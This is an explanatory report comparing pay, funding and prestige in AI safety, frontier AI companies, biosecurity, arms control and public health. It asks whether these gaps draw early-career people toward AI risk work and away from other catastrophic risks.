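# How pay and prestige draw early-career people toward AI and away from other catastrophic risks

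## The career choice and what could distort it

Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a global scale, such as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or loss of control over advanced AI. The people whose job is to reduce them work mainly in AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear policy and public health. These fields recruit from overlapping pools of graduates but differ widely in pay and prestige, and AI pays by far the most. Some people worry that money and status therefore draw talent away from risks where it is needed more. Others reply that AI is the larger danger and that people are right to work on it.

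The choice matters most in roughly the first five years of professional work, including fellowships and first jobs after a degree. A capable graduate who has studied some biology and statistics, can program, writes clearly and has no loyalty to any one risk could work on several of them. She could join a company that builds AI models or a nonprofit that tests them. She could also work on detecting new pathogens, write about missile treaties at a think tank, or track outbreaks for a state health department. Many people in her position meet these options through effective altruism (EA), a movement that compares causes and tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in EA, argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that the choice of problem may matter more than anything else for the good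 a career does.

### The employers and who pays them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three employ safety and policy staff as well as the people who build the models. Investors and customers fund them. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its first public share sale, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. It reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025. A company with that much money, competing with a handful of rivals for the same researchers, can afford to offer them very high pay.

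AI safety organisations are nonprofits and public bodies outside the frontier companies that work to reduce risks from AI. METR, for example, tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be. Britain's AI Security Institute does related, publicly funded work in government. The nonprofits are funded mostly by philanthropy, and a few donors give most of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers on the EA Forum, estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving, will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than all the others in its table combined. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Another fund on the list distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. The OpenAI Foundation, which the digest estimates will give $250 million, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so some of the money for outside safety work depends on the value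 of a frontier company.

Biosecurity nonprofits work on pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and rules for companies that make synthetic DNA, among other things. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of both biosecurity and AI safety, so the two can be compared within one budget. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Both budgets have grown rapidly, but the AI budget has stayed at least five times as large. A single AI grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, is about as large as all the biosecurity grants made so far in 2026.

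Arms-control think tanks such as the Arms Control Association study nuclear weapons and advise governments on limiting them. Another, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, has 51 to 100 employees, according to 80,000 Hours' job-board profile *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. Private foundations pay for much of this work, and they have less to give. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's largest philanthropic funder, announced awards of $300,000 to $800,000 to each of twenty organisations in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Its nuclear grants since 1983 total about $180 million, not adjusted for inflation. Coefficient Giving committed nearly twice that sum to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

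Nuclear policy used to have more private money. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest philanthropic funder, withdrew in the early 2020s, which 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* describes in the context of a longer decline since the Cold War. Carnegie Corporation of New York has since gathered other donors into a consortium, but its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) put their first commitments at only about $10 million. Many of the most influential nuclear jobs are in government anyway, in defence and foreign ministries and on legislative staffs. 80,000 Hours guesses that several hundred people contribute to the decisions that affect the risk of nuclear war.

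Government public-health agencies watch for outbreaks, run laboratories and organise vaccination. In the United States these are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the state and local health departments. Taxpayers fund them, and legislatures decide how much. *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*, a September 2026 report from the nonprofit Trust for America's Health, found that about 3 percent of American health spending in 2024 went to governmental public health. Congress held the CDC's funding at roughly $9.1 billion for 2026. Much of the federal money is passed on to state and local departments, so a federal cut can lead a county to lose its epidemiologist. CIDRAP News' *State, local public health officials grapple with fallout from funding, job cuts* cites a 2022 report in which federal sources made up 55 percent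 of local health departments' budgets. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that the CDC cut 30 percent of its workforce and was still slow to hire more than a year later.

The CDC's $9.1 billion budget is several times what philanthropists will spend on AI safety this year. But a large budget does not mean large salaries when law and civil-service rules set pay scales and most of the money goes to programmes.

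### Pay gradients and prestige gradients

A pay gradient is the difference in total compensation (salary, bonus, benefits and the estimated value of shares) that a person of given skill and experience would get in one field rather than another. The definition holds skill and experience fixed because comparing the average machine-learning engineer with the average epidemiologist mixes up what the fields pay with who works in them, and only what the fields pay can draw our graduate toward one of them.

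Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. By comparison, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has advertised a directorship in biological policy, for people with at least five years' experience, at $152,000 to $172,000 a year, so the average Anthropic holding equals more than 250 years of that salary.

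The comparison overstates the financial advantage of AI work for someone choosing today, because it sets wealth built up over several years against one year's salary, and the average hides very large differences between employees who joined early and late. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, found in the company's filings that employees' stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, had an average exercise price of $2.91, while new investors paid $83 per share. A graduate who joins after the listing receives shares valued near the market price, so she does not start with that gain. Her offer would still be large, but the pay gap she faces is a good deal smaller than the headlines about millionaires suggest.

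A prestige gradient is the difference in how much peers and later employers esteem work in one field compared with another. It is harder to observe than pay because nobody publishes it. One small sign of it is that the 80,000 Hours job board lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on risks from nuclear and biological weapons, among places promising for "helping AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well".

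People also go into fields with more openings, which is easy to mistake for an effect of pay or prestige. In April 2026 the *opportunities board* on the effective-altruism movement's main website had 179 listings in AI safety and policy and 38 in biosecurity. The post *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that the community working on catastrophic biological risks leans toward mid-career and senior professionals, and it urges students to start the kind of campus groups that helped AI safety grow. A graduate who applies to ten AI fellowships and one biosecurity fellowship may be responding to the number of openings rather than to salary.

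### What one more person is worth

The marginal value of an entrant is the risk reduction that one more person adds to a field, given who already works there. Because of diminishing returns, this can differ greatly from the field's overall importance. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less valuable work left to do. 80,000 Hours therefore assesses a problem by its scale (how much good solving it would do), its solvability (the share of it that doubling the effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how few people work on it or how little money it receives).

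In an invented example, the best project in biosecurity is worth 100 units of risk reduction, the second best 50 and the third 33, so that the nth person adds 100 divided by n. AI safety is ten times as important at every step, with projects worth 1,000, 500, 333 and so on. If AI safety already has 40 people and biosecurity has 3, the next entrant would add about 24 units in AI safety or 25 in biosecurity, so she would do slightly more good in biosecurity despite AI safety's greater importance. If AI safety had only 20 people, she would add about 48 units there, and it would clearly be the better choice.

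These invented numbers follow a pattern that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the law of logarithmic returns. In an area with many different problems to solve, total benefit grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress. The value of one more person is therefore inversely proportional to the number already there. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drug approvals in the United States, which have risen in roughly a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. He presents the law as an approximation that fails for very young fields, which may return more than it predicts, and for nearly finished ones, which may return less.

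As 80,000 Hours concedes, neglectedness is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, and a field may be empty because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. The essay *Against neglectedness* also argues that some work yields little or nothing until all of it is complete. Nobody knows how much AI safety work is like this, but if a method for controlling advanced AI is useless until its last component works, the hundredth person on the project could contribute more than the first.

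### Being pulled, and being pulled to the wrong place

People are misallocated among risks if moving some of them would reduce total risk. Even a steep gradient in pay or prestige causes misallocation only when it pulls people to where they do less good. If AI safety is short of people relative to its importance, high pay there moves them in the right direction. If graduates ignore pay altogether, a pay gradient has no effect.

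In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI (the chance that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) at about 20 to 30 percent and that from biology at about 1 to 3 percent, deferring to a colleague on the biological figure. She still advised a number of generalists in AI safety to switch to biosecurity, arguing that it was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work to do.

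Some replies disputed her comparison. One pointed out that percentages of existential risk leave out much of what is at stake with AI, including whether a small group uses it to seize power and how good the future is if things go well. On that view, people should work on whatever will most shape the future, and AI is the obvious candidate. Another commenter saw little evidence that biology poses an existential risk at all. If either is right, AI's greater importance may outweigh its crowding, in which case the graduate who follows the money into AI safety has chosen the right field.

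Pay alone doesn't show which work is most important. In most labour markets, a high wage means that somebody badly wants what the worker produces, but a lower chance of nuclear war benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so hardly anyone buys it. Frontier AI companies pay according to what customers and investors expect from their models. Salaries at AI safety organisations are a slightly better guide to importance because they depend partly on what a few donors think the work is worth, but they are also affected by competing offers from the companies. Some pay gaps are compensating differentials, meaning extra pay for an unattractive job or lower pay for an attractive one. Someone who accepts less to work on pandemics may do so because they like the work.

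Headcounts also don't account for how much people differ in impact. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so losing one gifted virologist to AI could matter more than losing a dozen people poorly suited to biology.

### Three movements into AI

People who worry about the pull of AI often run together three different movements, and the case for concern differs in each.

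Cotra would like to see the movement of people from other risks into AI safety partly reversed. When a pandemic researcher retrains to evaluate AI models, biosecurity loses a person and AI safety gains one. The switch lowers total risk only if that person would reduce risk more in AI safety than in biosecurity.

When someone leaves an AI safety organisation for a frontier company, biosecurity and arms control don't directly lose anyone. The effect of the move depends on the work she does there. She may do safety research with better access to the newest models than any outsider has, or she may make those models more capable. Coefficient Giving believes that many people, especially frontier-company staff, could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund them. It is also encouraging its grantees to consider "higher salaries to compete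 for top talent". Higher salaries should help AI safety organisations keep their staff, but they also widen the pay gap with any biosecurity nonprofit that has had no such increase, which can draw more people away from work on other risks.

When people move into AI from ordinary careers, the fields working on other risks need not lose anyone. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, consulting and communications, who found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Hiring a new graduate who would otherwise have joined a bank also need not take anyone from work on other risks. If AI safety doubled in size by hiring only from banks and software firms, biosecurity would not shrink, although it might miss out on some people who would otherwise have joined it.

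## Pay at frontier AI companies and AI safety organisations

Frontier AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, while AI safety nonprofits pay in cash. Their offers are hard to compare because the value of shares depends on when an employee joined, how long they stay and how the share price changes. Paying in shares also makes average pay a poor guide to what someone would earn in a first job. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put Anthropic's compensation costs for the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

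### Salary, options and stock units

Base salary is the part of an offer that a graduate can count on. OpenAI's advertised salaries started above $200,000 for many roles, plus shares (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Salaries rise with seniority, but much less than shareholdings do. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, about three times that starting salary. Most of their pay that year came as stock and options (KSL, *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*).

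Companies grant equity in two main forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later, normally at its value on the day of the grant, so she gains only if the price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give her a share once she has met certain conditions. It is then worth the full share price, so it keeps some value even if the price has fallen since the grant.

Both usually vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying. Commonly, a quarter of the grant vests after a year and the rest in instalments over the next three years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after one year. On a four-year schedule, that person would have kept about a quarter of the package.

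Private companies often add a second condition, that stock units turn into shares only after the company lists on a stock exchange. Some of the units that Anthropic granted the Amodeis in 2026 depended on their staying at the company, and others depended on the listing. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that these units pay out quarterly over several years once the company is public.

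Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of its staff's pay comes as shares. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes the cost of share-based pay and charitable contributions. Matching donations made up about $2 billion of the $3.1 billion difference, so share-based pay was roughly $1.1 billion, or less if there were other adjustments. If the $1.7 billion compensation bill includes share-based pay, about two-thirds of the bill was shares. At that rate, each employee would cost the company about $840,000 a year in shares and $445,000 in salary, benefits and payroll taxes.

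These accounting costs can be far below what employees end up with. Under American accounting rules, companies value a grant on the day they make it, so later rises in the share price don't count. In an extreme case given by Gerut, Anthropic valued the Amodeis' 2025 share awards at about $13 million in its filing, but they would be worth about $330 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Companies also don't record the cost of units that depend on a listing until the listing happens. If ordinary employees' units carried that condition too, the third-quarter figure left out part of their pay.

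The best-known figure for OpenAI is also an accounting cost. Its share-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Fore cites. The total was about $6 billion, or 46 percent of the company's revenue. When Google went public in the early 2000s, its average was about $250,000 after adjusting for inflation, a sixth as much.

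An average across 4,000 people combines the pay of star researchers with that of recruiters and sales staff. Tim Tully of Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, told *Fortune* that research scientists can receive share grants of $2 million to $4 million at a startup that has reached its fourth main funding round. These grants cover several years, so one worth $4 million that vests over four years adds $1 million a year to total compensation.

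### Who holds Anthropic's $232 billion

The average of $44 million per Anthropic employee is the market value of awards that had built up over the company's whole life, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is the cost of one year's share-based pay.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before it sells them shares, listed about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. The article multiplies their total by the offer price of $83 to get the $232.5 billion used to calculate the average.

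This total excludes nearly all the founders' wealth, because it counts only options and stock units and the founders already own most of their shares outright. Each of the seven cofounders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. The options and units that Gerut describes come to at most about 7 million per founder, or 50 million for all seven. That is less than 2 percent of the pool, so excluding the founders would hardly change the average.

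The pool also leaves out shares that ordinary employees already own, so it understates their wealth. The terms of the listing give a rough idea of the gap. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a cap of 10 percent of the group's restricted holdings. If the 315 million is that cap, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, some 350 million more than the pool contains. Because the group includes former employees, dividing by the current headcount gives only an approximate figure per person.

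The pool is also worth less to employees than it looks. They would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise all their options, and they owe tax on their gains. More importantly, about $85 billion of the total, more than a third, is in stock units, which had not vested at the time of the listing. Employees will get that money only if they keep working at Anthropic.

The prospectus gives only totals, so estimates of how unevenly employees share them come from models. Cameron cites an estimate from the website Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a lower CNBC count of at least 400 people with more than $100 million.

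If Hill.com's estimates are right, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 or so people with less than $10 million make up nearly half the workforce but together hold at most $25 billion, about a tenth of the pool. Even so, IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts the share of employees who are millionaires on paper at about 96 percent, so recent hires have done very well too.

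### Why the date of joining matters so much

Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have joined since. How much they gain from their shares depends heavily on when they joined. Companies often set a recruit's share offer in dollars and convert it into shares at the current price, so the same offer buys fewer shares as the company becomes more valuable.

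The table uses valuations from Sacra to show what a grant worth $1 million on the day an employee joined would have been worth at the listing, when Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion. The results are upper limits because the company issued new shares in the meantime, which reduced the fraction of the company that each existing share represents.

| Date of grant | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the grant at the listing |
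|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24.4 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $8.2 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.9 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.6 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.0 million |

Someone who joined in March 2025 could have gained about fifteen times as much as someone who accepted the same dollar offer fourteen months later. People who joined even earlier did better. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received options on 1.4 million shares when he joined in 2024. Those shares are worth about $116 million at the offer price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

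A graduate who joins now would need impossibly high growth to catch up. If she received $400,000 of stock units, the share price would have to rise 110-fold for them to reach $44 million. That would value Anthropic at about $165 trillion, more than the annual output of the world economy.

### What the listing changed

Before a company goes public, its employees can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale for them. In February 2026, Anthropic launched an offer of $5 billion to $6 billion for the shares of current and former employees, at a valuation of about $350 billion. Those who sold received roughly a quarter of what the same shares would have sold for nine months later, but they had cash and no longer depended on the company going public.

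The listing created a daily market for the company's stock, but employees cannot yet sell freely. They are subject to a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling all at once. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35 percent becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch lists further releases of restricted shares between December 15 and February 2, and says releases will continue over the following year until holders can sell everything.

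These restrictions matter much less to someone who joins today than to people who already hold shares. If a new employee's first units vest after a year, most of the lock-up will have ended by then, and she can sell them as they vest. Google DeepMind employees have long been able to do the same, because their parent company, Alphabet, is already listed.

Employees bear the risk of a fall in the share price until they can sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17 and ended the next at $88.30. The average holding, calculated the same way as the $44 million, fell by about $12 million over those two days. The longer-term risk is larger. Sacra counts about $895 billion of commitments to buy or lease computing capacity and other infrastructure, compared with $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If demand for Anthropic's models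 falls short of expectations, those contracts could sharply lower the share price, and an employee could lose their savings and their job at the same time.

Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The company seems to want recruits who have thought about that possibility. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining mainly for the money, and the question may also help the company screen them out.

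According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders also receive Class E stock, which gives them a vote on certain limited matters but has no economic rights.

### What an entrant can expect

Many roles at OpenAI have starting salaries of more than $200,000. These are the most useful guide to what a frontier company might pay our graduate, but they may be too high for a first job, since a role advertised without a degree requirement can still call for years of experience. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 450 openings in the United States, in areas from research to product policy and sales. Few explicitly required a degree. OpenAI instead asked for demonstrated ability, technical depth and commitment to its mission, which a new graduate may find harder to show than a diploma.

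Its internships are closer to the level of a student or recent graduate. One in software engineering paid $60 an hour, or $28,800 for twelve full-time weeks, which is equivalent to about $125,000 a year. Company fellowships and residencies are also temporary, so much of their financial value is the chance of a permanent job afterwards.

In a hypothetical offer for a permanent job, a company gives our graduate a salary of $200,000 and stock units worth $400,000 on the day she joins. A quarter of the units vest after one year and the rest vest in equal quarterly instalments over the next three. If the share price stays the same, the units add an average of $100,000 a year, which brings her total compensation to $300,000 a year before bonus and benefits. If the price halves soon after she joins and stays there, she gets $250,000 a year. If it doubles instead, she gets $400,000. If she leaves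 after eighteen months at the original price, she keeps $150,000 of the units and forfeits $250,000.

On these assumptions, shares make up a third of her pay, compared with perhaps two-thirds for the average Anthropic employee. Salary therefore matters more in a first job than headlines about the listing suggest. Shares become more important if she stays, because companies commonly grant more each year and the instalments from successive grants overlap.

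### Pay at AI safety nonprofits

Nonprofits have no shares to give, so their pay is easier to observe. In the United States, they must also file a public tax return each year, Form 990, on which they name certain well-paid people and state what each earned.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected pay figures for many AI safety and effective-altruist organisations while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. The figures cover 2019 to 2023 and come from a database run by the news organisation ProPublica. In 2023 the most common level of pay was about $178,000. Kidd concluded that employees in these fields were highly paid but that pay was inconsistent, with organisations of similar size, such as the research groups Redwood and FAR AI, paying different amounts for equivalent roles. He suspected that differences in funding were the main reason and that inconsistent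 pay policies might also play a part.

Kidd's data leave out many people who earn less than $100,000, because the form doesn't require organisations to name them. He thought this made little difference to the yearly medians, since salaries seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of salaries form a bell curve. Most salaries then bunch together and a few are very high. His reasoning holds if salaries do follow this distribution. For example, if the logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented but plausible value), a distribution that peaked at $178,000 would have a median of about $209,000, and only about 3 percent of people would earn less than $100,000.

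But this assumes that the missing people follow the same curve as the ones in the data, which is doubtful given the form's other rules. An organisation lists its officers, directors and trustees, its most senior managers, and only the five highest-paid of its remaining employees who earn more than $100,000. A junior researcher on $130,000 at a group of thirty people would probably not appear. Kidd's figure is therefore a better guide to the pay of leaders and senior staff than to a graduate's starting offer, which was probably much lower.

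Kidd's choice of organisations also affects his results. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit, whose best-paid staff almost certainly worked for its commercial arm. He included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), although its highest earners were probably paid by a separate company that does not file the form. He also combined AI safety groups with other effective-altruist organisations, so $178,000 is not the typical pay for technical AI safety research.

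The figure is also from 2023. Pay has probably risen since then, especially at groups that compete directly with the companies for staff, as Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown.

### Why nonprofits pay less, and policy groups least

Technical groups generally have to pay more than policy groups because their employees have better-paid alternatives. A nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities needs people who can run experiments on large models. A frontier company would hire many of these people to do similar work, so the nonprofit loses them if it pays too little. A policy group competes mostly with think tanks, universities and government offices, which pay much less than AI companies, so it can fill its posts at lower salaries. But frontier companies also hire policy staff, and an analyst who understands AI well may have an offer from one.

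Funding adds to the difference, because a technical group with a large grant can afford to compete for scarce researchers, while a small policy group with the same ambitions may not. Kidd's finding that similar organisations paid differently for equivalent roles suggests that outside offers don't fully determine salaries, and that groups have some choice over what they pay, within the limits of their budgets and habits.

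Both kinds of group pay less than the companies, partly because donors get fewer people for their money when salaries rise. At Anthropic's average cost of nearly $1.3 million per employee, a nonprofit with twenty researchers would need about $26 million a year for pay alone. Coefficient Giving expects to commit roughly $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Spent entirely on pay, that would cover a year's pay for fewer than 800 people at Anthropic's rate, or about 5,600 at $178,000 each.

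If the best researchers are as far ahead of the median as 80,000 Hours estimates, a donor might do better to pay ten of them what an AI company would than to hire seventy others at ordinary nonprofit salaries. But it is hard to know in advance who the best researchers are, and a group that pays one researcher seven times as much as her colleagues may struggle to keep them.

Part of the pay gap may be a compensating differential, meaning that some people will accept less money to work for an organisation that can criticise the companies openly or has no commercial reason to build more capable models. People would probably accept even lower pay if only nonprofits did safety work, but those who want to reduce risks from AI can also do so at a company, for company wages.

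Nonprofits can attract entrants without matching the companies' average pay, because the companies offer entrants less than the average. If our graduate's alternative is the invented offer of $200,000 in salary and $100,000 in shares a year, a technical nonprofit that pays $200,000 would give her $100,000 a year less, and she might accept that for work she prefers. Keeping her from leaving five years later is harder. By then, a peer who joined the company could have several overlapping share grants, and if the share price has kept rising, those grants may be worth more each year than the nonprofit pays its director.

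## Pay in biosecurity, arms control and public health

Employers that work on pandemic or nuclear risks almost never pay in shares, so a posted salary range is close to what a new employee earns. In the United States, most early-career jobs in these fields pay between $50,000 and $100,000. Senior staff at the better-funded employers earn two or three times the entry-level salary.

### Biosecurity nonprofits

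The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs a biology programme that works on rules for new biotechnology and on preventing the development of biological weapons. In 2025, NTI's *Program Associate/Program Officer, Global Biological Policy and Programs* post paid $66,000 to $100,000, depending on experience and which of the two titles the candidate received. The work included doing research, writing memos for NTI's leaders and helping with international meetings. NTI preferred people with two to six years of relevant experience, so a new graduate would probably have struggled to get the job, even at the lowest salary.

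Someone with five or six years' experience could also fit the programme's directorship, which pays $152,000 to $172,000. Moving from the top of the junior range to the bottom of the director's would raise her pay by half. Such openings are rare, though. The two NTI jobs that 80,000 Hours listed in autumn 2026 were the directorship and a senior post in nuclear policy, and neither was for beginners.

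SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, develops early-warning systems for pandemics and studies biological risks from advanced AI. An office job there starts at a higher salary than NTI's policy job. SecureBio's *Operations Associate/Specialist* posting, which closed in September 2025, listed a salary of $80,000 to $105,000 for work such as processing invoices, organising retreats and helping with hiring. SecureBio preferred candidates with a year or two of experience but didn't require it.

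SecureBio's scientists earn more. In early 2026 the salary range for its Metagenomics Scientist post was $130,000 to $150,000. Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, in this case wastewater or a nasal swab, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. SecureBio required a doctorate and at least two years of applied experience, or a master's degree and at least five. American doctorates in biology usually take five or six years, so a candidate with one would usually start at least seven or eight years after college.

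Location may explain part of the difference in pay between the two employers. SecureBio's office is near Kendall Square, where many biotechnology companies hire people with the same laboratory training, while NTI competes for policy staff mostly with Washington think tanks and government offices. SecureBio also matches retirement contributions up to 4 percent of salary, worth $5,200 to $6,000 a year to the scientist, and gives at least twelve weeks of fully paid parental leave. It offered up to $4,500 to anyone who referred the scientist it hired, so it may have expected good candidates to be scarce even at this salary.

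### Arms control

Entry-level pay in arms control varies little between employers. The Council on Foreign Relations paid $55,000 to $58,000 for its *Research Associate, Nuclear Security and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025) post and asked for a bachelor's degree and one year of administrative or internship experience. The associate would spend half the time supporting a senior fellow on nuclear energy and security, and the rest helping other fellows and programmes.

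The Federation of American Scientists offered a little more, $62,000 to $68,000, for a research and program associate with one to three years' experience (*Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project*, 2026). About half the job was research on the world's nuclear arsenals, using sources such as satellite images and treaty disclosures. The other half was logistics and administration, including help with grant proposals and reports to funders. The job came with a retirement plan and health insurance, and a union bargained over its terms.

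Some people enter through fellowships such as the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which places recent graduates with nonprofits in Washington for six to nine months. According to the fellowship's *Application Information*, fellows receive $4,283 a month, part of the cost of health insurance and $1,200 for conferences or courses. The fellowship also advertises the monthly pay as an annual rate of $51,396, but fellows earn about $25,700 in six months or $38,500 in nine, and then have to find a job. They can work on pandemics or on AI in a security context for the same pay, so this is one of the few ways into catastrophic-risk work in which choosing AI brings no extra money.

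The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* (2025) pays $66,000 to $137,000 for a year of research, depending on whether the fellow is a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher or a junior faculty member. Applicants must have a doctorate or law degree, or be in the last year of a doctorate. If doctoral students get the lowest rate, they earn about as much as the Federation of American Scientists pays an associate with a bachelor's degree. Carnegie planned to appoint at most one fellow.

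Senior posts can pay well. NTI's nuclear opening in autumn 2026, for someone with five to nine years' experience, paid about $127,000 to $172,000, with the same maximum as its biology directorship. At the junior end, NTI's lowest salary for biology policy falls within the Federation of American Scientists' range for nuclear research. Policy work on pandemics and on nuclear weapons therefore seems to pay about the same, at least at these employers. In biosecurity, people with laboratory skills have the clearest financial advantage.

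### How nuclear professionals see their careers

In June 2019, N Square, an initiative that brings new people and methods into the nuclear field, began interviewing professionals in Washington about what held the field back. *The Greater Than Report* found that nearly all of the more than 70 interviewees, who came from all career levels, described a field without clear routes to promotion, in which people advance by "haphazard hops" between organisations. Early- and mid-career staff cared a great deal about compensation. They wanted sufficient base pay, as well as parental leave, retirement plans and health insurance, so that they could imagine staying.

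Besides pay, many of them complained about a "toxic" culture that made people feel inferior and drove good colleagues out, and some thought it risky to challenge established ideas. N Square drew these themes from 270 pages of interview material but didn't count how many people raised each one, so its findings don't show which complaints were most common.

*Evolving the Field* (2022) reports the results of a survey by Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports work to reduce nuclear threats. The survey received 158 responses in December 2021, from a sample that the report's summary calls unrepresentative. Two-thirds of respondents named dwindling funding as the field's most critical challenge, as did 71 percent of those at organisations based in the United States. Between 35 and 40 percent named each of three other problems: competition between organisations, the lack of a mass movement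 for disarmament, and stale ideas. Nearly half the respondents were executives or senior leaders, who have to raise the money, so they may worry more about funding than junior analysts do.

*The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, a 2026 essay by Gross for the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, argues that paths into nuclear careers have narrowed as governments and philanthropists moved money to pandemics, AI and climate. Gross adds that work on arms-control treaties used to train inspectors, analysts and diplomats. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Without a treaty to verify, fewer people learn how verification works, which will make the next treaty harder to negotiate.

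*The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (Manning, 2026) gives no employment figures, but it reports that disarmament organisations are generally not hiring much and that a team commonly has only one or two members under 27. Manning, a Scoville fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that junior staff feel isolated and risk burning out because they have so few peers and many senior colleagues work from home. Manning considered writing about the need for more jobs but proposed more social events instead, because money for new salaries is so hard to find.

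*Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, covers a different group, the people who make and protect American nuclear weapons and secure nuclear power plants. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex and funded the paper, has about 62,000 people across its offices, laboratories and plants, all but about 2,000 of whom work for contractors. Another 7,000 or so guard nuclear weapons for the Air Force and Navy, in jobs that require only a high-school diploma. Hardly any of these people do the work of an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, so the size of this workforce doesn't measure how many jobs there are in arms control.

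Even so, staff in the weapons complex make some of the same complaints. In exit surveys across the complex, they gave slow career progression as a main or secondary reason for leaving. At the national laboratories, pay was a secondary reason, particularly where housing is expensive. Median tenure at the laboratories, plants and security sites fell from twelve years to eight over the past five to ten years. Junior staff in McAllister's interviews and discussions wanted formal training and clear steps to promotion, much as N Square's interviewees had.

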